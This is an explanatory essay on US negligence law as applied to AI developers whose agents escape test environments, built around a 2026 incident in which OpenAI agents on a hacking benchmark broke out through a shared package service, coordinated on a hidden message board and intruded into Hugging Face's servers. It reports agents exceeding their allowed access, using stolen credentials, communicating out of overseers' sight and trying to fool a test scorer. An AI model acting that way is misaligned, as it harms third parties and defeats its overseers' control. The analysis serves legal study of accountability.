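# Negligence liability of AI developers for failures to contain their agents

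## Negligence law and the containment of AI agents

AI companies increasingly run their models as agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a command line, a browser or a network connection. Much of this happens in internal tests that outsiders neither see nor agree to. If an agent escapes its test environment and damages someone else's computers or data, the owner may sue the developer (the company that trained the model) for negligence, the tort of harming someone by failing to take the reasonable care owed to them. Such an escape happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents left a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Whether the victim has a good claim depends on legal rules much older than computers and on what a careful developer would have done to contain its agents.

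### Torts and the courts that make the rules

A tort is a civil wrong, other than breach of contract, for which the injured person (the plaintiff) can sue the alleged wrongdoer (the defendant), usually for money. Battery is a tort, and so is careless driving that injures someone. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* lists the aims of tort law as compensating the injured, deterring excessive risk and righting wrongs. Writers on AI safety care mostly about deterrence, since a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it.

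Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, and judges made most of it by deciding cases. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes it as 50 closely related bodies of law, any of which a legislature can change by statute. The differences can be large. State courts have disagreed, for example, about whether gun manufacturers are liable for mass shootings, and they could disagree about the liability of AI developers too.

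Because so many courts decide cases, finding the rule takes work, and lawyers often start from the Restatements, which set out judge-made law as numbered rules with commentary. The American Law Institute, founded in 1923 by a group of prominent judges, lawyers and law professors, publishes them. According to *Concluding the Restatement (Third) of Torts* (Stier and Robinette, 2024), the Restatement of Torts was one of the Institute's first four and has been the most influential.

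A Restatement is part description and part recommendation. According to The ALI Adviser, the American Law Institute's website about its projects, the drafters establish which rule most courts follow, look for a trend in recent decisions, ask which rule fits best with the rest of the law, and compare the merits of the competing rules. If 30 states have adopted one rule but the 20 that considered the issue most recently adopted another, the drafters may choose the rule of the 20, provided they say so and explain why. Restatements are not binding, and Brooklyn Law School classes them as commentary rather than primary law, though it adds that many courts find them highly persuasive. The Institute is now completing a third Restatement of Torts, which it expects to replace the second entirely.

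No Restatement deals with AI. The American Law Institute announced a project on the subject in 2024, but it will produce Principles, which are addressed mainly to legislatures, agencies and private actors (American Law Institute, 2025). Mark Geistfeld, one of the project's two Reporters (its lead drafters), explained in the announcement, reproduced in The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, that there were too few decided cases to restate. The project covers only bodily injury and property damage. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, the other Reporter, Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School, defends negligence as the main legal basis for holding AI developers to account. Given his role, his views may well carry into the Principles.

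In a tort case, the judge decides questions of law, including whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, and can dismiss a claim that would fail even if every allegation in it were true. The jury decides what happened and whether the defendant's conduct was reasonable. This division matters for a new technology because a ruling that there is no duty can bar a whole category of claims, while a jury's verdict settles only one dispute. Judges make such rulings partly on grounds of public policy. For example, according to a comment in the Third Restatement that Ramakrishnan quotes, courts have ruled that car dealers need not check whether their customers have valid driving licences, even though some unlicensed customers will foreseeably hurt people.

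### The elements of negligence

If a driver looking down at her phone runs a red light and hits a cyclist, breaking his leg and wrecking his bicycle, the cyclist can sue her for negligence. To win, he must prove duty, breach, causation in fact, scope of liability and harm. He must show that his case is more likely true than not, which Choi (2024) describes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* as a likelihood above 50 percent.

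*Duty of care* is the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to cause a given kind of harm to a given class of people. Nobody would contest the duty here, because drivers owe it to everyone else on the road. Choi notes that duty goes unchallenged in most negligence cases, since modern courts tend to recognise a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. One exception is that a passer-by who merely sees the cyclist lying in the road generally has no duty to rescue him.

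*Breach* is conduct that falls short of reasonable care, meaning the care a sensible actor with the defendant's knowledge and skill would take in the circumstances. The standard is objective, so the driver cannot excuse herself by showing that she passed her test last week or was doing her best. Sometimes a statute specifies what reasonable care requires. Traffic law requires drivers to stop at a red light, and many courts would treat her violation as strong or even conclusive proof of breach.

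To decide *causation in fact*, courts compare what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had taken reasonable care. If the driver had stopped, the cyclist would have ridden home unhurt, so her carelessness caused his injury. If he had slipped on ice and broken his leg before the car reached him, she would owe him for the bicycle but not for the leg.

*Scope of liability*, which older cases call proximate cause, limits the claim to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct negligent. Suppose the cyclist leaves hospital, takes a later train than he had planned, and is injured again when it derails. But for the collision, he would not have been on that train. However, derailment is not one of the risks that make running a red light careless, so the driver is not liable for the second injury.

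*Harm* is the last element. A driver who runs the light and hits nobody may get a ticket, but she has not committed the tort. Some losses also do not count. The cyclist can recover his medical bills and lost wages because they follow from his physical injury. A café at the junction that loses a morning's trade while the police close the road has suffered pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's own person or property. Courts often dismiss such claims, according to Choi because the amounts are hard to measure and the number of people who could claim may be unlimited.

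### Remedies, and liability without fault

A plaintiff who wins normally receives money damages. Compensatory damages make up for the loss, and in bad cases punitive damages are added to punish the defendant and discourage others. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, with penalties for disobedience. The ALI Adviser reports that the Restatement volume on remedies, whose text the Institute's members approved in 2026, covers injunctions against threatened torts as well as continuing ones. An injunction could in principle stop a dangerous AI testing practice before it harms an outsider, whereas damages come only after the intrusion. But a person who does not know that a test is running cannot ask a court to halt it.

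Negligence is also a form of liability for fault. If the driver had run the light because of a sudden stroke, with no earlier sign of illness, the cyclist would ordinarily recover nothing for his broken leg. Under strict liability, the defendant pays however careful it was. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the standard examples of a person struck by rubble from a neighbour's dynamite and a person whose neighbour's pet tiger bites off their hand. Both can recover even if the neighbour took every reasonable precaution. Weil would extend similar treatment to the most advanced AI development. Under existing negligence law, the victim of an escaped agent has to show that the developer did something wrong.

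### Agents and the tests that developers run on them

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. On its own it can only produce text or other data. It becomes an agent when a developer surrounds it with software that carries out what it writes. The model writes a command, the software runs it on a computer and feeds the result back as new input, and this repeats until the task is finished. Ramakrishnan describes agents that work this way with a terminal, a web browser, or a keyboard and mouse.

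This loop makes containment a legal question. A chatbot's bad answer usually hurts no one until a person acts on it, but an agent can do the damage itself. In an early and mild example from 2025, an OpenAI agent spent $31 of a newspaper columnist's money on a dozen eggs without being told to buy them. Reinforcement learning can make such overstepping more likely. A model tries a task many times, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, even if it did so by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, inferred in a May 2026 report quoted by Ramakrishnan that this kind of incentive lay behind conduct that several companies had seen in their models, including getting around constraints and faking the checks on their work.

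Developers use many of these agents only internally, running them for tests, training or research without releasing them. According to Ramakrishnan, the main purpose of internal use is to speed up and eventually automate AI research, and developers also use some models to test and monitor others. An agent can therefore harm outsiders before any product launch. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) likewise argues that the largest risks arise during development as well as after adoption.

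Some of the riskiest internal work is safety testing. Before release, developers want to know whether a model can do things like find and exploit weaknesses in software. Because they have trained the model to refuse such requests, they learn little from a refusal about what it could do. They also can't count on the refusals lasting, since users find phrasings that get past them, and anyone with a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) can train the refusals away with modest technical skill. Developers therefore need to know what the model can do without its safeguards, and the natural way to find out is to remove some of them for the test. There is a good argument that a careful developer *must* do this. But it means running a capable agent, with fewer safeguards than the public version, on a task that rewards breaking into systems.

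### Isolation, monitoring and response

During such a test, the safety of people outside the company depends largely on isolation, the technical barriers that keep an agent from reaching systems outside its permitted environment. This is often called sandboxing. The strictest version is a machine with no network connection. Many tests need looser isolation because the agent has to download software or use an online service to do its task, and every permitted connection is a possible way out.

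Monitoring means having people or software watch what agents do for signs of misbehaviour. It matters most once isolation has failed or is about to. Even a complete log is of little use to the owner of a computer under attack if nobody reads it until the following week. Response means that the developer stops the run, investigates, and warns those affected once there are signs of misbehaviour. A quick warning can let an outsider change passwords or disconnect a server in time to limit the damage.

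Van der Merwe and colleagues described a hypothetical case of this type in 2024. Researchers testing a model's abilities prompt it to write a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The worm exploits a weakness in the company's containment, escapes the test environment, and eventually causes significant property damage on millions of machines worldwide. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it plausible that the company would be liable under existing law. Their example focuses on the escape, but the word "eventually" suggests that the worm took time to spread, so someone could presumably have noticed it and raised the alarm before it reached millions of machines. A developer with a respectable sandbox might still have been careless about detecting the worm or raising the alarm.

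The outsider can take very few precautions. The cyclist could at least look both ways, but the owner of a distant server has no contract with the developer, no notice of the test and no say in how the developer runs it.

### Why existing law already applies

Ramakrishnan observes that tort law applies to new technology automatically, before legislatures act, and that ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. This is because negligence covers activities that create foreseeable risks of injury to others, whatever the tool, so a court does not first have to decide what kind of thing an AI model is. Product liability does require that decision, and no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Product liability also fits internal use badly, because it generally depends on a sale or other commercial distribution,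 and an agent that leaves a test environment has not been sold or distributed.

RAND's 2024 primer for developers and policymakers, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, took the same position earlier. It treats tort law as common law and works through the elements of negligence as they apply to AI development. Ramakrishnan co-wrote both the primer and the article with van der Merwe and Anderljung, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it looks. Others reached the same position separately. Choi argues that courts need not wait for legislation before allowing negligence claims against AI developers. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* calls tort liability "an ambient legal phenomenon", present in the background unless a law removes it, and finds no law that shields software in general.

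Negligence law applies, but no one knows how a case would come out. Courts have only begun to hear tort claims about general-purpose models, and the early claims concern chatbots. In one of the first cases, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the suit in 2025. The parties then agreed to settle, as most parties to tort cases do, and a settlement leaves no ruling on reasonable care for later courts to follow.

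American law is central to the subject because the main developers, and several of the lawsuits of 2026, are in the United States, above all in California. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect much of their analysis to apply in other common-law countries, such as the United Kingdom and Canada. English and Australian courts also impose a duty of care between strangers, but they approach new situations more cautiously than American courts. English judges extend the duty step by step from decided cases, while Australian judges weigh features of the relationship such as the defendant's control over the risk and the plaintiff's vulnerability. Courts in all three countries will usually reach the same result when a careless act directly damages a stranger's property. But in England, a judge without a jury decides nearly every negligence claim and gives written reasons that later courts and developers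 can read.

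## What happened when agents left their test environments in 2026

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is the best documented of the year's escapes. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible, and a detailed reconstruction from its logs followed later that month. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which reports what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices on behalf of the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research.

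The outside investigation leaves a large gap for a negligence claim because OpenAI and the investigators agreed in advance that it would not assess the company's safeguards or response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. Almost everything known about OpenAI's monitoring and response therefore comes from OpenAI, the likely defendant. Much of it is unflattering to the company, which is some reason to believe it.

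### The test and its safeguards

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In each task, an agent has to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sells to customers, and a research model that it had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The research model did most of the damage.

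OpenAI wanted to measure the most that these models could do, so it ran the tests without the separate classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests in its public products. The agents also lacked the detailed instructions to stay within bounds that customers get, and the second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that restoring its normal product software and instructions could cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than one percent of its earlier level. This suggests that a fairly easy precaution was available, though the company has an interest in showing that its commercial products are safe. The result also does not settle whether the test could still have measured the models' full abilities with these protections in place.

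OpenAI isolated each run in its own container, a walled-off software environment with no direct connection to the internet. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them reach an internal service that stored software packages and could fetch material from the internet. Many runs shared one instance of this service and one set of credentials. The agents eventually used the service both to reach the internet and to communicate with each other.

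When its agents breached Hugging Face, OpenAI had security software that looked for suspicious activity on its network. It also had a system that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but mostly used it on agents doing internal coding work, not on research runs. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the company's admission that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

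The test also had a flaw that made misbehaviour more likely. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and at least some of those are impossible. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another while looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had trained the agents not to give up, and when they could not solve a task honestly, they kept looking for another way to get a passing score.

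### Warning signs from May to July

The first signs came two months earlier, on 8 May, when an agent in a training run received a task that depended on online files it could not reach. It tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed. Within days, other agents were leaving requests for each other in the service's files. On 13 May, an agent in a run with internet access used a Hugging Face user's access token to look for a missing file. The token was already exposed online, but nobody had given the agent permission to use it.

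By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the package service. That same day, agents in a run with a different route to the internet used six more exposed tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face. An internal OpenAI team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access around this time. OpenAI describes that day's activity on Hugging Face as unrelated to the July intrusion, and does not say in its report whether any of its staff knew of the activity in May. But OpenAI's agents had misused Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face's servers.

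On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. That advice is probably the most useful fact in the report for a plaintiff, because the monitoring had worked and responders had understood much of the activity it had detected.

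The run continued until the agents' activity overloaded the service late on 4 July. After a second alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had administrator-level control. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of the next day, OpenAI had blocked the flaw, reported it to the software's maker and removed the shared credential from new runs. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board or its significance, although responders had identified it on 27 June.

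Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as showing that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. In its favour, OpenAI made real repairs in early July, and the agents' second escape was through a different, previously unknown flaw. But the company had just learned that agents could take over the package service, and it restarted the tests with agents still able to reach a rebuilt version of it.

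### The intrusion and its discovery

The agents were back on the internet on 8 July, the day after the tests resumed, and that evening one of them started a new message board. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

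On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Agents used these credentials, along with weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems, to begin running commands on its production servers on Saturday 11 July. Within 13 hours they had gone from one server process to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of linked machines).

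Hugging Face was the first to notice the compromise, through its automated detection system, and it cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the matter to law enforcement. It also changed its alerts so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its weekend response had been slower than it wanted.

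On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems, where agents had continued to break into internal infrastructure. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

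While investigating that alert on 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two that an intruder had stolen. The companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

OpenAI's warning therefore reached Hugging Face a week after Hugging Face had ended the attack, too late to limit the intrusion, though it could help explain it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as strongly believing that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but negligence does not require malicious intent.

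### Where the accounts differ

The sources agree on the outline but differ on several details, some of which could matter in court.

According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of the processes that handle datasets in Hugging Face's production systems, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for its cloud accounts, internal network and messaging platform. They also altered a private code repository, although the change never reached production. In a summary of its own reconstruction, reproduced in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face says that the only customer content accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the tests. The two accounts are compatible because OpenAI's covers Hugging Face's own code and credentials while Hugging Face's statement covers customer content, but anyone who read only the latter would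 underestimate the intrusion.

The agents also affected outsiders other than Hugging Face. They took over a customer's test application on Modal, a cloud computing provider, and attacked Hugging Face from there. They stored stolen material in another person's account on a service that OpenAI does not name. OpenAI found no effect on that service beyond the misuse of the account, and Modal has confirmed that its platform was not compromised. The customer whose application the agents took over may still have a complaint.

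The dates vary too. Hugging Face's reconstruction runs from 9 to 13 July and covers about 17,600 actions, whereas OpenAI dates the compromise of production systems from 11 July. The longer period seems to include preparations on the Modal customer's application, whose logs Hugging Face recovered. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face under 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, but the later technical report gives 17 July.

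Investigators disagree about the agents' motive. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI likewise describes agents looking for answers online. Wijk and colleagues read about 1,300 transcripts, relying heavily on AI assistance, and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many agents already had a way to produce the required answer, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it and hoped that Hugging Face's data would show them how to fool that check. Wijk and colleagues' explanation is better supported because it draws on the agents' own reasoning, which Hugging Face could not see. On either account, the agents wanted Hugging Face's data only to help them pass a test.

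The most important dispute is over when OpenAI knew. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which began the state's lawsuit against OpenAI in November, alleges that by OpenAI's own account it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But the technical report dates OpenAI's own alert to 19 July, before the exchange with Hugging Face on 20 July. OpenAI probably did not know before 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but it had known since at least 27 June that agents in this test were misusing the package service.

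### Other incidents, with one fact changed

NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta have both found their own systems hacking into places they should not have been. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. The misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet, so the agents could leave without defeating any barrier. A victim could point to an ordinary setup mistake without having to argue about whether anyone should have expected an unknown software flaw.

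The Meta and Google tests also involved an outside evaluator, Irregular, so a victim would first have to find out which company had set up the environment and which was supposed to be monitoring it.

An incident involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, stands out because notice came late. An operator that hasn't been told of an incident has no reason to check its patients' records, even if the agent has already stopped. The introduction to the California Attorney General's complaint also alleges that OpenAI agents accessed or attacked foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, but it does not name the databases.

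Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that, on 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI reportedly detected this within minutes, but the weak point was stopping the run, which took about two hours. The known consequences were trivial. However, the agents at Hugging Face spread from one process to several clusters in less than 13 hours, so a two-hour delay would be serious with a more destructive agent.

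### More than 80 losses of control

The California Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Public reports had covered 27 incidents. NPR notes that the higher figure is more than OpenAI had disclosed or outside researchers had found.

The complaint's count of more than 80 losses of control is not a count of successful attacks, because an agent can escape its developer's control without harming anyone outside. The count might include the agent that tried and failed to reach the internet on 8 May, and the agents that sent each other forbidden messages inside OpenAI's network. The complaint's introduction does not define a loss of control or say how many of the incidents reached an outsider. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that the Attorney General's office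 called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". That phrase adds to the confusion because it suggests something closer to hacking.

The number of incidents is also a poor measure of their size, since the July intrusion involved about 700 agents and several victims but could count as one. Many of the unreported cases may have been minor, so the gap between 27 and 80 does not prove that OpenAI hid more than 50 break-ins. The state alleges that OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about, and without those details nobody outside the company can tell how many were serious. OpenAI's spokesperson told NPR that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

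| Incident | Failed protection | Who detected it | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research runs, 26 May | Isolation | An OpenAI team noticed some of the forbidden internet access | Unauthorised use of Hugging Face users' accounts |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Isolation, monitoring and response | Hugging Face | Theft of credentials and private code, access to five customer datasets, clean-up work |
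| OpenAI's own research systems, 19 July | Isolation | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Exposure of OpenAI's internal passwords and keys |
| Anthropic's misconfigured tests, from April | Isolation | Anthropic | Breaches of three organisations; a malicious package ran on 15 systems |
| Meta's test with Irregular | Isolation | Meta | Unauthorised access to other systems |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | Isolation, then response | OpenAI | An unauthorised query to an outside chatbot |

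## To whom a developer owes a duty of care, and for which losses

Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's test, and the Modal customer whose application the agents took over may have had no dealings with OpenAI. Neither fact defeats a negligence claim. A duty of care is fairly easy to establish if the agents damaged something, but much harder if they only caused expense.

### The duty to strangers

According to *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), section 7 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts requires people and companies to take reasonable care whenever what they do could physically harm others. Physical harm includes damage to property. The company that runs the test is the actor that owes this duty. The agent can't owe it, because the law treats the agent as property and nobody can sue it.

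California's general rule, in section 1714 of the Civil Code, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing their property or person. Writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, Cuéllar (2019) explained that if the plaintiff suffered bodily injury or property damage, judges presume a duty and then ask whether there is good reason for an exception.

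The reasons for an exemption come mainly from *Rowland v. Christian*, a 1968 case in which a faulty tap injured a visitor's hand. Judges consider how foreseeable the harm was, how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered it, how closely it was connected to the defendant's conduct, how blameworthy that conduct was, and whether a duty would help prevent future harm. They also weigh the burden on defendants and the community, and the availability and cost of insurance. Judges apply these factors to a general type of conduct, so a court would ask whether developers who test hacking agents should be exempt from the ordinary duty, not whether OpenAI should have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

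Most of the factors favour a duty to a stranger whose servers an agent enters while the developer is using it internally. A developer that builds a sandbox for a hacking test has plainly considered that the agent might escape. The stranger can use server logs to prove the intrusion. The developer's conduct is closely connected to the harm because the developer chose the task, decided which safeguards to remove and could have stopped the run. A duty would also give developers a reason to prevent future escapes.

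The developer's best argument against a duty of care is the burden it would place on the community, because companies that fear lawsuits may run fewer of the safety tests that reveal what dangerous models can do. This is a good reason for a court to consider the test's value when deciding what reasonable care required, but not for ruling that the developer owed no duty, because such a ruling would also protect a developer that connected its test to the internet by mistake.

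The duty is more doubtful when a customer misuses a released model. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses a poorly safeguarded model to write a worm that causes millions of dollars of damage. The victim would be suing the developer for failing to stop someone else. Many courts treat unforeseeable misuse as an intervening cause that ends the defendant's liability, and some have protected gun manufacturers even where the misuse was foreseeable. A developer can't use these arguments when its own internal test causes the harm, because no customer is involved.

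### Why courts limit recovery for financial loss

The presumption of a duty does not extend to pure economic loss. In October 2015, gas began leaking from an underground storage site near Los Angeles, and the Southern California Gas Company took four months to control it. About 15,000 people moved out temporarily. Local businesses, including a taekwondo school and a day-care centre, lost many of their customers and sued. None of the named plaintiffs alleged personal injury or property damage. The court held that the company owed them no duty to guard against their lost income, even if its carelessness had caused the leak.

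The main problem was how to limit liability. The plaintiffs proposed to include every business within five miles of the leak, but Cuéllar saw no good reason to pay a business 4.9 miles away and refuse one at 5.1 miles. A supplier ten miles away might have lost just as much, and so might its employees. Liability also had no obvious end date, since the plaintiffs claimed that their losses had continued after the leak.

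Liability of such uncertain size is hard to insure, and it may drive companies out of useful activities. A business can more easily insure its own income, because it knows roughly how much it stands to lose. Cuéllar also worried that if the size of the evacuation zone determined who could claim, a ruthless company would have a reason to withhold information from officials so that they evacuated fewer people. Similarly, an AI developer that had to pay for every precaution outsiders took after a warning would have a financial reason to warn fewer of them.

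Cuéllar admitted that the rule is somewhat arbitrary and called it the "least-worst" one available. Nearly every American court that has considered the question follows it. In the clearest exception, a New Jersey court in 1985 let an airline sue over a railway fire that closed its terminal. Other courts have avoided following that decision.

California's main exception is for a *special relationship*, which exists when the plaintiff was an intended beneficiary of a transaction that the defendant carried out carelessly. If a notary botches a will, the person who should have inherited can sue. A restaurant could sue the contractor its landlord had hired to renovate the premises when the work was finished late. But investors who relied on an auditor's careless report about a company could not sue the auditor for negligence, even though their losses were foreseeable, because the audit was for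 the company.

Hugging Face does not fit this exception. OpenAI was one of its customers, but the test was not a transaction for Hugging Face's benefit. Hugging Face therefore has to show property damage or persuade a court that computer intrusions call for a different rule. Cuéllar left some room for the second argument in a footnote saying the court took no view on whether the same line-drawing problems arise in cyberspace. Those problems may well be smaller there, because logs can often show whose machines an agent entered, which gives a court a much clearer boundary than a five-mile radius.

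### Whether an intrusion damages property

The leading California decision on harm to computers is the state Supreme Court's *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Over 21 months, Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six emails criticising the company to thousands of its employees. Intel sued him for trespass to chattels, the tort of intentionally interfering with someone's movable property. It lost because the emails had neither damaged its computers nor impaired their functioning.

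Intel's staff had spent time trying to block the emails, but the court refused to count this as an injury to the computers. It reasoned that treating the effort to prevent harm as the harm itself would be circular. Loss of use can count, but only if it lasts long enough to estimate the resulting loss.

A judge in a negligence case would probably look to *Hamidi* for guidance on what counts as damage to a computer, even though *Hamidi* was not a negligence case and a developer whose agent escapes has usually not intended to interfere with anyone's property. Ramakrishnan cites the decision for the view that tort law offers no remedy when a model repeatedly enters a database without causing tangible harm or data loss.

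A victim like Hugging Face can distinguish the case on its facts. Hamidi did not break through any security barrier and used the email system for its intended purpose, whereas OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to run their own commands on production servers. The California Supreme Court also accepted that an earlier case involved real injury. In that case, a program searching for telephone access codes had overloaded a carrier's system and shut out some subscribers. An agent that crashes a server, or alters its software so that it malfunctions, has a similar effect.

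In a later California case, however, the plaintiffs claimed that the defendants had copied files containing private legal and medical information without permission. According to a summary by the law firm Severson & Werson, the claim for trespass to chattels failed because the copying had not corrupted the files and the plaintiffs could still use them. On this reasoning, copying secret code does not damage the code, even though its owner may lose a great deal of money.

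This distinction is awkward to apply to investigation costs. If the agent altered files, the cost of finding and repairing them follows from property damage, so the owner should be able to recover it. If the agent only read the files, the cost of the investigation looks more like the cost of the time Intel's staff spent blocking emails, and may not be recoverable. But the owner doesn't know which happened when it hires the investigators, so it would be strange if it could recover the cost of a careful investigation only when they found altered files.

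### Companies that hold other people's data

Cuéllar's footnote on cyberspace cites *Dittman v. UPMC*, a 2018 decision of the Pennsylvania Supreme Court. Criminals had stolen employees' personal data from UPMC, a hospital company. The court let the employees sue UPMC for negligence even though their losses were purely financial. It held that UPMC owed them a duty, independent of any contract, because it had required them to hand over the data and had then stored it on a system connected to the internet.

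A court could accept *Dittman* and still reject a stranger's claim against the developer of an escaped agent, because the relationships differ. UPMC knew whose data it held, and the employees could not protect that data once they had handed it over. An AI developer does not know whom its agents might attack, has taken nothing from those people for safekeeping, and may face claimants who run their own security.

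In another respect the stranger's case is stronger, because a developer whose agent escapes has supplied the intruder, while UPMC failed to keep one out. If storing data carelessly creates enough risk to justify a duty, running a hacking agent carelessly should too. That argument should be strongest in Pennsylvania. In California, the stranger would still have to explain why the court should extend the duty beyond the intended beneficiaries of a transaction.

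As a result, people whose data or credentials the agents took from Hugging Face may have a better negligence claim against Hugging Face than against OpenAI, even though Hugging Face was itself a victim. Hugging Face held their data, while OpenAI had no relationship with them.

### Hugging Face's losses

Hugging Face does not seem to have published a list of its losses with a value for each. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports only that the intrusion reached some internal databases and service credentials. Later, fuller accounts give enough detail to sort the losses by type, but not to value them.

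The servers are the best starting point for a claim. Hugging Face could argue that rebuilding the affected machines was repair, because a server that may still contain an intruder's software is not fit for use. OpenAI could reply that the hardware was unharmed and that Hugging Face rebuilt the machines as a precaution. Hugging Face has the stronger argument if it can show that the agents changed the software on each machine. If it can show only that they had access, *Hamidi* is a serious obstacle.

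The agents' edit to a private code repository is the clearest known change to stored data, but it would probably bring little in damages because it never reached production. Any downtime could bring more. If rebuilding took machines out of service long enough to measure the cost, Hugging Face could claim for the loss of use and any resulting loss of income.

Hugging Face would struggle to recover for the private code the agents downloaded and the customer datasets they accessed, because it still has all of this material. The stolen credentials also still worked after the theft, and Hugging Face replaced them to prevent further harm. A court that followed *Hamidi* closely might refuse to count the cost of replacing them, even though leaving them in place would have been reckless.

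The investigation, which required outside forensic specialists, may well have been Hugging Face's largest expense. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, analysing the intrusion meant submitting the attacker's code to commercial AI tools, which complicated the work. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI spent 3 million GPU hours (hours of computing on specialised chips) on its own investigation, which would cost 3 million dollars even at one dollar an hour. OpenAI's investigation covered far more activity, so this figure is only a rough indication of what such work can cost. Hugging Face would have the best chance of recovering its investigation costs if it tied them to the servers it had to repair.

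The improvements to its alerts are a different matter, because compensatory damages do not pay for better security than the victim had before.

The best-known figure, $100 million, is the value of the computing power that Hugging Face's CEO, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to provide, and does not measure any of these losses. *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026) reported on 27 July that he made the request in a post on X, where he also asked for records of what the agents did. TechSpot explains that he wanted computing power, not cash, so that developers and researchers could build new cybersecurity tools, and its headline adds that he was not suing. The Next Web's headline, however, makes the request sound like a bill for damage.

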